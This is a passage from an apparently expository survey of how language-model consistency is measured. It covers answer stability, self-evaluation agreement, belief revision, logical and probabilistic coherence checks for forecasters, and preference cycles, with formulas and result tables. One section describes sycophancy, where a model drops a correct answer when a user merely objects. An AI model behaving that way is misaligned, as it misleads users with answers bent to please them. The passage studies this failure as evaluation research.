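D is a distance scaled to run from 0 to 1. Wu and colleagues mainly use maximum mean discrepancy, which measures how far apart two sets of samples are after software has converted them to numerical features. Errica and colleagues use a simpler distance, which is easier to show in an example. If a model answers 1869 in 27 of 30 runs on the original question and in 18 of 30 runs with added sentences, and answers 1859 in the rest, then D is ½(|0.9 − 0.6| + |0.1 − 0.4|) = 0.3 and C3 is 0.7.

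Wu and colleagues tested how well C3 separates right answers from wrong ones. For each question, they collected 30 answers with added sentences and 30 without from 16 models. Ten more models answered only the statistics questions, bringing the paper's total to 26. The table gives the average AUROC of C3 and three alternatives: agreement between repeated answers, agreement between answers to paraphrases, and the model's own stated confidence.

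| Benchmark | C3 | Repeated answers | Paraphrases | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVAMP (arithmetic problems) | 0.917 | 0.861 | 0.841 | 0.532 |
| FActScore (biographies) | 0.873 | 0.858 | 0.828 | 0.496 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 0.847 | 0.812 | 0.778 | 0.528 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 0.823 | 0.792 | 0.773 | 0.490 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.722 | 0.643 | 0.634 | 0.542 |
| MMLU High School Statistics | 0.597 | 0.577 | 0.547 | 0.496 |

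C3 came first on all six benchmarks, but its average lead over repetition was only about 0.04. It had a larger advantage in calibration on SimpleQA, where its average gap between score and accuracy was 0.17, compared with 0.39 for repeated answers and 0.78 for stated confidence. The gap for stated confidence was so large because models often stated near-certainty in wrong answers. On biographies, repetition was slightly better than C3 at picking out the false ones by another measure, the area under the precision-recall curve.

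Paraphrasing did worse than plain repetition in every comparison. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the language models that write the paraphrases, which can change a question's meaning. An evaluator then counts a justified change of answer as instability.

As defined, C3 doesn't measure how scattered the answers are. A model that guessed in the same random way with and without the added sentence would score 1, because its two answer distributions would be identical. In practice, its score would depend on how the software estimates the distance between those distributions from a limited number of samples.

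Like the other agreement measures, C3 misses errors that models make consistently. On the statistics questions, where C3 was only slightly better than guessing, Wu and colleagues found a cluster of questions that models consistently got wrong. They call these questions "biased", and they use "brittle" for questions that models usually get right but with unstable answers. They see brittle questions as a possible sign that models have memorized a benchmark, but the paper doesn't check whether those questions appeared in training data. Both labels are relative, because the dividing lines are the median accuracy and median C3 over all questions.

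### Whether a model accepts its own examples

Giving the model a different role is a larger change than rewording the prompt. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* has a model produce something that meets a condition, such as a valid example of a concept, and later asks the same model whether the output meets that condition. The study covers 491 concepts and ten models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. In one failure, Gemini 2.5 Pro offered the six-yard line on a football pitch as an example and listed several of its attributes, such as being clearly marked. When it later judged this output, it denied that the line had all of them.

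Some of the tests are easier to pass by luck than others, so the paper corrects for chance in the same way as Goel and colleagues' κ. The adjusted agreement is 0 at chance level and 1 when the model always agrees with itself.

For single valid examples, the average score was 0.89. With a yes-or-no verdict, where chance agreement is 50%, this means models accepted about 94% of their own examples. The average was lower when a model had to produce an invalid example (0.67) or list several valid ones (0.60). A model that tends to say yes would approve its valid examples regardless of what it understood, so the lower score on invalid examples may be more informative. The paper acknowledges that it can't fully separate agreement from this tendency.

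Developers want such agreement in systems where a model reviews its own work, because a reviewer that applies different standards from the writer is little use. The "dilemma" is that models with higher agreement also repeated more errors from a collection of medical mistakes that physicians had confirmed, even after the paper corrected for the models' scores on medical exam questions. A rise of 0.1 in adjusted agreement multiplied the odds of a mistake by about 1.12, which would raise a 50% chance to 53%.

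This relationship appears only across models. Within a single model, higher agreement on a concept didn't predict more mistakes (p = 0.66). The evidence for the dilemma is therefore a comparison of ten models, which also differ in training, size and style. Most of the relationship may come from one kind of test, in which a model gives a correct answer with incomplete reasoning and then approves it, since the relationship was much weaker without that test. Medical advice that omits a warning sign is a similar failure, so the test may have measured a tendency to accept incomplete answers.

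Testing generator-evaluator agreement resembles testing for "Potemkin understanding", a term Mancoridis and colleagues introduced in 2025 for a model that can explain a concept correctly but can't apply it. The two tests count different things as failure. Suppose a model correctly explains that a haiku has lines of five, seven and five syllables, writes one whose last line has six, and then approves it. This is Potemkin understanding because the poem contradicts the explanation, but the model passes the agreement test because it approved its own poem. Someone has to count the syllables to detect the mistake, whereas the agreement test needs no outside check.

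### Failing to change an answer

*DERELAB* (Sadhu, Shahad and Marino, 2026) tests the other requirement, that answers should change with the evidence. Its software generates conversations about default rules, which hold unless there is an exception. In a simplified example, a model reads that deraws usually glow and that Kitylu is a deraw, and concludes that Kitylu glows. It then reads that Kitylu is an exception and should withdraw the conclusion. The invented words prevent the model from relying on remembered facts, and the software uses the rules to work out the right answer after each new fact.

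Without extended reasoning, Qwen3-32B kept its first answer in 48% of conversations where the right answer changed, and GPT-5.1 did so in 43%. With extended reasoning, Qwen3-32B kept its first answer in only 3%.

A model can give up its first answer and still update badly. GPT-5-mini kept its first answer in just 2% of conversations, but on turns where it had said yes and a new fact defeated the conclusion, it gave the right answer only 20% of the time. For GPT-5.1, the figure was 3.5%. When the new fact supported a yes, the models did far better, and Sadhu and colleagues call this difference confirmation bias:

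bias gap = accuracy after supporting evidence − accuracy after defeating evidence

The gap between GPT-5.1's accuracy after supporting evidence and its accuracy after defeating evidence was 0.94. A program that always answered yes would have a gap of 1, because it would be right after all supporting evidence and wrong after all defeating evidence. A large gap is therefore evidence of a failure to revise, but it can't show that the model weighs evidence by whether that evidence agrees with its view.

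Some models recognized that a fact weakened the conclusion but still repeated the conclusion. GPT-5-mini labelled defeating facts as weakening 95% of the time, yet rarely revised its answer. The order of the questions, which shouldn't matter, also affected how well models recognized a fact's effect. When Sadhu and colleagues asked about the effect before asking for the conclusion, Qwen3-32B's accuracy on the effect fell from 80% to 41%, and Gemma 4 31B's fell from 97% to 26%.

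The study also includes inheritance problems, in which members of a category share its properties unless something blocks the inheritance. Some of the new facts in these problems concern a different branch of the category tree and shouldn't affect the answer. The last column of the table shows how often a model wrongly changed its answer after such a fact.

| Model | Kept first answer when the truth changed (default rules) | Kept first answer when the truth changed (inheritance) | Changed answer after an irrelevant fact (inheritance) |
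|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 43% | 5% | under 1% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 5% | 5% | under 1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12% | 34% | 36% |

Llama 3.1 8B was both too rigid and too easily swayed on the inheritance problems, so the two failures aren't opposite ends of one scale. Gemma 4 31B did well on all three counts. GPT-5.1 was as steady as Gemma when given irrelevant facts, but it had trouble with default rules, which a test using only irrelevant facts would not have shown.

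### Giving up a right answer under pressure

A model can also abandon a right answer when a user objects without giving a reason. If it has correctly answered 1869 and the user replies "I don't think so, are you sure?", it shouldn't switch to 1859. Researchers call this tendency to side with the user sycophancy. DERELAB doesn't test it, because every update in its conversations states a fact.

An objection can still carry some information, depending on who makes it. Suppose a model is 90% sure of its answer, or odds of 9 to 1. If a user objects to right and wrong answers equally often, an objection shouldn't change those odds. If the user objects to 60% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones, an objection is three times as likely when the answer is wrong. The odds then fall to 3 to 1, or 75%, so the model should become less confident but keep its answer.

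Counting how often a model changes its answer under pressure isn't enough to measure how often it wrongly gives in, because some of the changes will be corrections. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 questions right and changes 30% of its answers when challenged, whether they were right or wrong. It loses 24 right answers and gains at most six, so its accuracy falls to 62% or lower. A model that starts with only 20 right answers and changes them at the same rate loses six and can gain up to 24, so the same weakness could look like an ability to correct mistakes. An evaluator should therefore count changes from right to wrong separately from changes from wrong to right. A neutral follow-up, such as a request to repeat the answer, would show how many changes happen without any objection.

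## Whether related answers obey logic and the rules of probability

The answer to one question can limit the answer to another, even when the questions are not paraphrases. For example, a model that dates the opening of the Suez Canal to 1869 should give a low probability to an opening before 1861. An evaluator can check such pairs without knowing when the canal opened, because two answers that together break a rule of logic can't both be right.

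### Three rules for yes-or-no answers

*Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2025) surveys the rules that researchers test most often. Negation consistency requires a model to accept exactly one of a statement and its denial. Llama 2 70B broke this rule when it answered "true" both when asked whether an albatross is an organism and when asked whether it is not one. Implication consistency requires a model that accepts p to accept whatever p implies. Iron is a metal, so a model that answers that a material is iron shouldn't answer that it is not metal. Under transitivity, if p implies q and q implies r, then p implies r. Macaw, an older question-answering model, broke this rule when it answered that a magpie is a bird and that a bird has wings, but that a magpie does not have wings.

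The transitivity check works only for rules without exceptions. The answers "birds fly", "penguins are birds" and "penguins don't fly" can all be correct, because "birds fly" is a default rule, the kind Sadhu and colleagues tested. An evaluator who automatically generates checks from such sentences will count some correct answers as contradictions.

A common score for implications is the share of rules a model breaks among those whose premise it accepts. If a model calls 20 materials iron and denies that three of them are metal, it breaks 15% of these rules. A program that answers no to everything never accepts a premise, so it can't break an implication, but it fails every negation check because it rejects both the statement and its denial. Evaluations can catch such programs by using several kinds of check, but the number of possible checks grows quickly with the number of statements. With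 100 statements, there are nearly a million ordered triples to test for transitivity.

*Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) tests newer models with logical reformulations, using 350 families of related questions. One reformulation is the contrapositive, which turns "if it is iron, it is metal" into "if it is not metal, it is not iron". Another only changes active voice to passive. The table shows some of the results in percent.

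| Model | Base question right | Consistent across the family | Consistent on contrapositives | Consistent on passives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 98.9 | 60.3 | 72.4 | 98.7 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, high reasoning effort | 96.0 | 85.4 | 94.5 | 98.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.9 | 86.6 | 93.8 | 98.7 |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning effort | 92.9 | 86.6 | 93.4 | 99.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 95.1 | 86.9 | 92.8 | 94.0 |
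| o4-mini | 98.6 | 96.9 | 98.6 | 99.7 |

Without extended reasoning, GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.4 were equally accurate on the base questions and equally stable when the grammar changed, but they differed by 26 points in consistency across families. Neither an accuracy test nor a simple paraphrase test would have revealed this difference. More reasoning made GPT-5.4-mini much more consistent but slightly less accurate on the base questions. It left GPT-5.4's overall consistency unchanged and lowered its accuracy by six points.

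Larger models are not always more consistent. *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* (2026) measures consistency using the probabilities that models assign to logically related statements, not their yes-or-no answers. Models often did badly on negation, and consistency on some constraints fell as models grew. One such constraint is that a broad consequence should get a higher probability than the specific fact that implies it, and smaller models were more likely to satisfy it.

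### Putting dates, places and relatives in order

Lin and colleagues tested transitivity on whole sets of objects at once. They had a model compare every pair of objects in a set, for instance by asking which of two people was born first, and drew an arrow from the earlier to the later one. If the answers are consistent, some order of the objects makes every arrow point forward. A loop such as A before B, B before C and C before A rules out any such order (choices between options can form the same kind of loop). For N objects, the score is

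inconsistency = backward arrows / (N(N − 1) / 2)

With three objects and one comparison per pair, the loop above has one backward arrow out of three, so its score is 33%. The score depends on the order of the objects, and no known method finds the best order quickly for large sets. Lin and colleagues therefore sort the objects by how many arrows point to each, so their score can overstate the inconsistency but not understate it.

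On three sets of 20 dated items, DeepSeek-R1 scored between 1.1% and 9.5%, and o4-mini between 3.7% and 14.7%. A score of 3.7% means seven backward arrows for 190 pairs. Llama 3 8B scored 24% to 27%, and DeepSeek-V2 16B scored 56% to 84%. Scores above 50% are possible because the model compares each pair in both directions and can contradict itself on a single pair.

GPT-4o placed 20 American cities without any inconsistency. Llama 3 8B's inconsistency was 82% from east to west but only 26% from north to south. Lin and colleagues attribute this kind of gap to the negative longitudes west of Greenwich, which require a model to work out whether −82 or −91 is further east. This confusion raises the inconsistency score only if a model makes the mistake some of the time. A model that always misread the minus sign would swap east and west for every city and still score a perfect 0%.

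In a further test, the models received ten relationships among 11 members of a four-generation family and had to infer the rest. The stated relationships determine every answer here, so the score is the error rate. It was 2% for o4-mini, 10% for DeepSeek-R1, 14% for GPT-4o and 69% for Llama 3 8B. Many mistakes involved in-laws or a person's sex. For example, DeepSeek-R1 described the same person as one relative's great-grandfather and another's grandmother.

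A set of answers can be consistent and still be false. Lin and colleagues imagine a model that places every country at the North Pole and gives each an area of one square metre. Its answers would be useless even though they would never contradict each other.

### Testing where no answer key exists

Logical checks are most useful for questions that nobody can answer yet. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) proposes them for models that may become better than the people who evaluate them. The method uses questions whose correct answers must be logically related. If a model gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the 2026 World Cup, it must also give Argentina at least a 50% chance of getting through the group stage. A lower figure proves that at least one forecast is wrong, but not which one.

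Fluri and colleagues tested consistency on Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays chess better than any human. Rotating or mirroring a board without pawns or castling doesn't change who is winning, so the program's evaluation should stay the same. Leela scores positions from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. Its evaluation changed by more than 0.5 on 0.09% of 200,000 such positions, or about 180. Letting it search eight times as many continuations reduced failures only by a factor of three to seven. In another test, GPT-3.5 decided whether suspects should get bail. In 78 of 1,560 cases, it refused bail but granted it when the researchers made the suspect's criminal record worse.

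They also had two models forecast future events and counted strong violations, those above 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Rule | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| An event and its denial add up to 100% | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Paraphrases get the same forecast | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Running totals never fall and records never get worse | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Conditional probabilities obey Bayes' rule | 68.6% | 58.8% |

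The scale exaggerates the apparent weakness in the last row, which GPT-4 seems to have done little to fix. Bayes' rule requires P(A given B) × P(B) to equal P(B given A) × P(A), and Fluri and colleagues take the square root of the difference between the two products. A difference of 0.05 therefore becomes 0.22 and counts as a strong violation, whereas a negation check fails only if the total is off by more than 0.2. Because the rows use different scales, only the columns can be compared with each other.

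Improving a model on one rule did not make it more consistent in general. When GPT-4 was prompted to write out the opposite question and answer both, strong negation violations fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but strong paraphrase violations rose from 12.5% to 17.3%. Random variation between runs accounted for less than a fifth of the strong paraphrase violations, so most of them came from differences in wording. These models are now old, but the logic of the test still applies. A violation proves that there is an error, though answers can pass every check and still be wrong.

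### Probabilities that pull towards the middle

Two rules of probability correspond to the logical ones. Under the complement rule, P(A) and P(not A) add up to 1. Under the conjunction rule, A and B together can't be more likely than A alone. People often break the conjunction rule, an error psychologists call the conjunction fallacy.

Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, combined judgements about single events, conjunctions and disjunctions into sums that should equal zero. They asked four models, GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two sizes of Llama 2, about 24 pairs of events, such as rainy and cold weather on a random day in England. Two of the sums are

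Z₁ = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B)

Z₃ = P(A) + P(B and not A) − P(A or B)

No model was fully coherent, though the larger ones came closer than the smaller ones. The errors also followed a pattern that psychologists have found in people. Sums with equal numbers of plus and minus signs, like Z₁, tend to come out near zero, while sums with an extra plus sign, like Z₃, tend to come out too high.

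Zhu and Griffiths explain the pattern by a pull towards 50%. In their preferred theory, a judge with a coherent underlying probability θ considers N imagined samples and mixes them with a prior of strength β that favours the middle. The average judgement is then

N/(N + 2β) × θ + β/(N + 2β)

With N = 8 and β = 1, the judge reports 0.8θ + 0.1 for an event with true probability θ. Suppose the true probability is 0.3 for A, 0.2 for B without A, and therefore 0.5 for A or B. The judge reports 0.34, 0.26 and 0.50, so Z₃ is 0.10 instead of 0. The four additions of 0.1 cancel in Z₁.

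Such a judge passes both simple checks on average. Its figures for A and not A still add up to 1, because the pull towards 50% is symmetrical, and its figure for A and B stays below its figure for A. Individual answers would fail only because of random variation. An evaluator who tests only complements and conjunctions could therefore miss a systematic bias that Z₃ detects. The pull towards 50% is a conjecture about language models, and Zhu and Griffiths acknowledge that their data fit equally well with a rival theory in which random noise distorts the samples.

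### What a bettor could win

Betting gives a common unit for measuring different kinds of incoherence. Suppose a model assigns a 60% probability to an event P and also 60% to not-P. By those probabilities, a ticket that pays $1 if P happens is worth $0.60, and so is a ticket that pays $1 if it doesn't. A bettor who sells the model both tickets at those prices takes in $1.20 and pays out $1, because exactly one ticket must win, for a guaranteed profit of $0.20. If both probabilities were 40%, the bettor would instead buy both tickets for $0.80 and collect $1. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book.

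If prices were fixed, a bettor could repeat a profitable trade forever and win an unlimited amount from the smallest inconsistency. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) therefore treats the model as a market maker whose prices move as the bettor trades. Moving a price from p₀ to p earns the bettor ln p − ln p₀ if the event happens and ln(1 − p) − ln(1 − p₀) if it doesn't. The paper measures the size of a violation as the largest profit the bettor can guarantee.

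Let a be the model's probability for P and b its probability for not-P. The bettor moves the first price to p and the second to 1 − p, so that the two add up to 1. The total profit over both markets is

if P happens: 2 ln p − ln[a(1 − b)]

if P doesn't happen: 2 ln(1 − p) − ln[(1 − a)b]

Raising p increases the first profit and reduces the second, so the guaranteed profit is largest where the two are equal. Setting them equal and solving for p gives

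p = √[a(1 − b)] / (√[a(1 − b)] + √[(1 − a)b])

Putting this p back into either profit gives the violation:

V = −2 ln(√[a(1 − b)] + √[(1 − a)b])

For a = b = 0.6, both products under the square roots are 0.24, so p is 0.5. The violation is −2 ln(2 × √0.24), or 0.041. If P happens, the bettor loses ln(0.6/0.5) = 0.182 on the first market and gains ln(0.5/0.4) = 0.223 on the second, for a net gain of 0.041, equal to the violation. If P doesn't happen, the bettor gains 0.223 on the first and loses 0.182 on the second, so the net gain is the same.

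The value of p also serves as a repaired forecast. In log-odds, it is the average of the model's direct probability for P and the probability implied by its answer about not-P. Here, those probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4. Their log-odds, 0.405 and −0.405, average to 0, so p is 0.5.

Paleka and colleagues count a check as failed when V reaches 0.01, which is roughly the violation for answers of 0.5 and 0.6. For answers of 0.6 and 0.6, the total exceeds 100% by twice as much, but the violation is four times as large. The measure is also stricter near certainty. Answers of 0.89 and 0.01 are ten points short of 100%, and 0.5 and 0.6 are ten points over, but the first pair's violation is 0.057. It is larger because 0.89 means odds of about 8 to 1 for P, while 0.01 implies odds of 99 to 1.

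### Whether consistent forecasters are more accurate

Paleka and colleagues used the measure to test whether consistency can stand in for accuracy before a question's outcome is known. They used questions whose answers became known after the models' training ended, 242 from prediction sites and 1,000 written from news articles. From such questions they built sets of related questions whose answers should obey ten rules. They built the forecasters on eight models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview.

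They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster that always says 50% scores 0.25. In the table, a positive correlation means that forecasters with larger violations tended to make worse forecasts.

| Rule | Prediction-site questions | News questions |
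|---|---|---|
| Negation: P and not-P add up to 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Consequence: if P implies Q, P is no more likely than Q | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| Conditional: P(P) × P(Q given P) = P(P and Q) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Expected evidence: P(P) is the average of its values with and without Q, weighted by the chance of each | 0.20 | −0.11 |
| All ten rules together | 0.62 | 0.49 |

Consistency was therefore a fair guide to accuracy overall and a very good one for conditional probabilities. For negation, the simplest rule, more consistent forecasters tended to be less accurate on the news questions. The high correlation for the conditional rule may be partly due to chance, because comparing ten rules across a small group of forecasters will produce some high correlations by luck, but it held up on both sets of questions.

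Much of the relationship between consistency and forecasting accuracy may only reflect that better models do better at everything. In results from Paleka and colleagues, the error rate on MMLU, a general knowledge test unrelated to forecasting, had correlations of 0.55 and 0.38 with the Brier scores. The combined consistency score had correlations about 0.1 higher, at 0.62 and 0.49. A second consistency measure, which counts how many standard deviations the answers lie from those of a coherent simulated forecaster, had higher correlations still, at 0.85 and 0.66.

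Even OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the stronger reasoning models at the time, failed more than half of the negation checks on both sets of questions. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026) extends the betting approach to stock market forecasts. It scores a whole set of forecasts at once instead of checking selected rules, and it too finds that more coherent models are more accurate.

### Probabilities that depend on a hidden fact

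The rule of expected evidence is a case of the law of total probability, which Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tests in more detail. This single-author preprint from October 2026 covers seven current models. For an event X and a hidden variable Z with possible states z, the law says

P(X) = Σ_z P(z) × P(X | z)

In Potash's test, the model has to infer the hidden variable from records in the prompt. One prompt contains three news sources' reports on whether a textile plant will close by the end of the year. Careful sources are right 85% of the time and careless ones 55%, and the model has to judge which kind each source is from how often that source was right before.

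The correct probability that one of the sources, the Vigoum Gazette, is careful is 0.258. If it is careful, the plant will close with probability 0.114, and if it is careless, with probability 0.374. The law then gives

0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307

which is also the correct direct answer. Potash puts each of the five questions (the closure, the two kinds of source, and the closure given each kind) to the model in a separate call, so the model can't adjust one answer to fit another.

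The residual is the gap in log-odds between the direct answer and the answer that the model's other four figures imply. If a model got those four right but said 0.40 when asked directly, its residual would be −0.405 − (−0.814), or 0.41. Near 50%, a residual of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points. Before taking log-odds, Potash limits every probability to between 0.01 and 0.99, because 0 and 1 have infinite log-odds.

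Other prompts contain an inspection log from which the model infers a machine fault, or a claim with several parts, each reported by sources of varying reliability. Potash replaced the names in these claims with invented ones so that models couldn't answer from memory. Most kinds of problem come in two versions, one that states every number and one that uses words such as "usually". Every problem has a known correct answer, so Potash can measure coherence and accuracy separately.

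### Separating noise from persistent incoherence

A residual on a single question can arise in two ways. The model's judgements may really be inconsistent, or its answers may just vary from one wording to the next. To tell these apart, Potash asked some questions in three wordings and split the residual of problem i under wording k into a lasting part and noise:

r_ik = μ_i + e_ik

The variance of the three residuals of a problem, averaged over all problems, estimates the noise variance σ². The average of three noisy values still contains noise with variance σ²/3, so even a perfectly coherent model would have problem averages that differ from zero. The estimate of persistent incoherence subtracts this remainder:

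persistent = √(mean of r̄_i² − σ²/3)

where r̄_i is the average residual of problem i over its three wordings. If the difference under the root is negative, the estimate is 0.

In an invented example, one problem has residuals of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, with an average of 0.4 and a variance of 0.01, and a second has residuals of −0.3, 0 and 0.3, with an average of 0 and a variance of 0.09. The noise variance is the mean of the two variances, 0.05. The mean squared average is (0.16 + 0)/2 = 0.08. Subtracting 0.05/3 leaves 0.063, and the persistent part is the square root of that, 0.25. It comes entirely from the first problem, where the model is wrong in the same direction under every wording.

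All seven models answered the same 1,590 prompts. The table gives the results in log-odds, except in the last column, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. The error is the average distance between the direct answer and the correct one.

| Model | Mean residual | Persistent incoherence | Noise | Error | Reasoning tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.08 (0.02–0.13) | 0.16 | 0.34 | 400 |
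| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.00 (0.00–0.14) | 0.34 | 0.38 | 500 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.27 (0.10–0.40) | 0.30 | 0.37 | 16,900 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 (0.00–0.32) | 0.51 | 0.47 | 7,200 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.28 (0.10–0.40) | 0.50 | 0.73 | 4,400 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.11 (0.00–0.25) | 0.53 | 0.41 | 6,700 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.35 (0.15–0.48) | 0.64 | 0.50 | 1,100 |

GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 were the most coherent, with average gaps of 1.5 and 1.9 percentage points, a difference that was not statistically significant. Claude Opus 5.5's persistent incoherence was estimated at 0.00, but the interval reaches 0.14, so it may still have some.

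Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 have the same mean residual and similar noise, but most of GLM's incoherence disappears when Potash averages over wordings, while Gemini's remains. A user could therefore improve GLM's coherence by asking several times and averaging the answers, but Gemini's average would still be inconsistent. DeepSeek V4-Pro was almost exact on most problems, with a median residual of only 0.013, but it was far off on a few. Squaring gives those few a large weight, so its persistent figure is higher than its mean residual.

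For most models, the persistent errors are positive on some problems and negative on others, so adding or subtracting a constant wouldn't correct them. Claude Haiku 5.5's direct answers were on average 0.14 above what its other figures implied, and Gemini's were 0.11 below. In the problems about claims with several parts, where the event is a conjunction, Haiku's bias is what the conjunction fallacy would produce, but Gemini's is in the opposite direction.

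When inspection logs or track records included every number, no model's mean residual exceeded 0.055, so simple arithmetic was not the difficulty. On claims with several parts and only verbal descriptions, the mean residual reached 0.64 for Gemini and 0.80 for Haiku. Vague wording can't fully explain these higher residuals, because the same two models stayed at 0.08 and 0.11 on verbal fault-diagnosis problems. The models' probabilities for the states of a hidden variable nearly always added up to about 1, so a complement check would have passed models that were clearly incoherent on the harder rule.

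Potash also tested a causal version, in which two models made a revealing mistake. In a table of 300 batteries, 67% of those charged slowly kept most of their capacity. But technicians had used slow charging mainly on batteries from an older production line, which lasted longer when charged that way. If every battery had been charged slowly, the figure would have been

0.54 × 0.79 + 0.46 × 0.39 = 0.605

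When asked directly for this second quantity, DeepSeek V4-Pro gave 0.6735, the exact rate among batteries that had in fact been charged slowly. It gave every number on the left-hand side correctly in separate calls. GLM made the same kind of error about fast charging on the same problem. On the other causal problems, all seven models were consistent to within 0.01.

### Incoherence as a warning sign

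Potash used the correct answers to test whether a large residual predicts a wrong answer. Within each model, the size of the residual correlated with the error of the direct answer, with rank correlations between 0.40 and 0.62. Gemini's average error was 0.41 on problems with a residual of at most 0.1, and 1.68 on those with a residual above 0.5. Users can calculate the residual without knowing the correct answer, so it could help them identify answers to distrust.

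Part of this correlation is mechanical. The residual is the distance between two estimates of the same quantity, so it can't be larger than their two errors combined:

|residual| ≤ error of the direct answer + error of the implied answer

If the residual is 0.6, at least one of the estimates must be off by 0.3 or more. The direct answer is also used to calculate both quantities in the correlation, so a large error in it tends to enlarge the residual. If the errors of the two estimates were independent, normally distributed and equally large, the rank correlation would be about 0.37. Real errors don't fit those assumptions exactly, but the example shows that a figure of 0.40, as for Haiku, can arise without a deeper connection between incoherence and poor judgement. A large residual is just as useful a warning to users if the correlation is only a result of how the quantities are calculated.

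The residual doesn't show whether the direct or the implied answer is more accurate. On problems where the residual was above 0.5, the implied answer was closer to the truth 64% of the time for Gemini but only 28% of the time for Haiku. Across all problems, the implied answer was closer less than half the time for every model.

A small residual is only limited evidence that a model's answers are accurate. On the 94 of 130 tests where GPT-6.1 Sol had a residual of at most 0.1, its direct answers were off by 0.25 on average, or about six percentage points for probabilities near 50%. Some of that error reflects how the model converts words like "usually" into numbers, for which the "correct" answer is partly arbitrary. Gemini and GLM were equally coherent, with the same mean residual, but Gemini's average error was 0.73 and GLM's was 0.41.

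Potash found no general link between coherence and the length of a model's reasoning. The two most coherent models reasoned least, but they differ from the others in many other ways. Comparing problems within a model has its own flaw, since a hard problem can cause both longer reasoning and a larger residual. Potash therefore compared the three wordings of the same problem. The wording that led to longer reasoning was neither more nor less coherent, with correlations from −0.08 to 0.13 and intervals that all included zero. (Whether errors scatter more when a model reasons for longer is a separate question.)

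The split between noise and persistent incoherence is estimated from only 83 tests from 57 problems, so the intervals are wide. The models also ran at different reasoning settings. Grok ran at low effort to save money, while DeepSeek and GLM ran at high effort because they have no medium setting. Potash gave each wording to a model only once, so the "rewording noise" also includes variation that would occur even if the prompt stayed the same.

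### Coherent forecasts that carry no information

A forecaster that answers 0.5 to every question passes the negation check with a violation V of 0, because its forecasts for P and not-P add up to 1. Paleka and colleagues point out that it also passes the checks for paraphrases and expected evidence. On Potash's problems with two hidden states, its residual would also be 0, since 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5. But a user learns nothing from its forecasts, because they are the same whatever the evidence.

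The conditional rule does catch a forecaster that always answers 0.5. If P has probability 0.5 and Q given P has probability 0.5, then P and Q together should have probability 0.25, but the forecaster answers 0.5. The violation is 0.069, about seven times the threshold for failure. A forecaster can't pass the conditional check just by staying near 0.5, which may help explain why this check tracked accuracy better than the negation check did.

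A slightly more elaborate program would pass even this check. It could treat every basic question as an independent coin flip and calculate the rest, giving 0.25 to "P and Q", 0.75 to "P or Q" and 0.5 to "Q given P". If the basic questions are logically unconnected, the program satisfies all ten rules, and its Brier score on those questions is still 0.25. Coherent forecasts can also be worse than uninformative. A forecaster that gives 0.9 to every event that does not happen, and 0.1 to its negation, has a violation of 0 and a Brier score of 0.81.

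An incoherent forecaster does have to be inaccurate somewhere because, as Zhu and Griffiths explain, probabilities that match the true frequencies are always coherent. They also cite a proof that for any incoherent set of probabilities, some coherent set is closer to the truth. For example, suppose a forecaster gives a probability of 0.6 to each of two events, exactly one of which will happen. Whichever event happens, the average Brier score is (0.4² + 0.6²)/2 = 0.26, and changing both forecasts to 0.5 improves the score to 0.25.

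The repair is certain to improve the two forecasts taken together, but only by a small amount, and it doesn't improve each one. If P happens, the forecast for not-P gets better but the forecast for P gets worse, because it moves from 0.6 to 0.5. Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that generates related questions, repairs the answers in this way and returns only the repaired forecast for the original question. With GPT-4o-mini as the underlying model, the forecaster became more consistent on the rules used for the repair, but not reliably more consistent on other rules or more accurate.

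## Whether a model's choices form a stable ranking

Models can also contradict themselves when they choose between options instead of comparing facts. These choices are neither true nor false, so an evaluator can only check whether they are consistent with each other, which is called preference coherence.

Preferences are complete if, for any two options x and y, the chooser prefers x, prefers y or is indifferent. They are transitive if a chooser that prefers x to y and y to z also prefers x to z, and the same holds for indifference. When preferences over a finite set of options meet both conditions, a utility function U can describe them by giving each option a number, so that U(x) > U(y) exactly when the chooser prefers x to y. Only the order of the numbers matters, so utilities of 3, 2 and 1 describe the same ranking as 100, 5 and 0.

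### A cycle that no ranking fits

Suppose a model repeatedly compares three drafts of a letter, two at a time, and picks A over B, B over C, and C over A, each in 70% of runs. A utility function would need U(A) > U(B) and U(B) > U(C), which together imply U(A) > U(C), but the third comparison requires U(C) > U(A). Any ranking of the drafts agrees with at most two of the three majority choices. The model would also be easy to exploit, because it would pay a small fee to swap B for A, another to swap A for C, and a third to swap C for B, and end up with the draft it started with.

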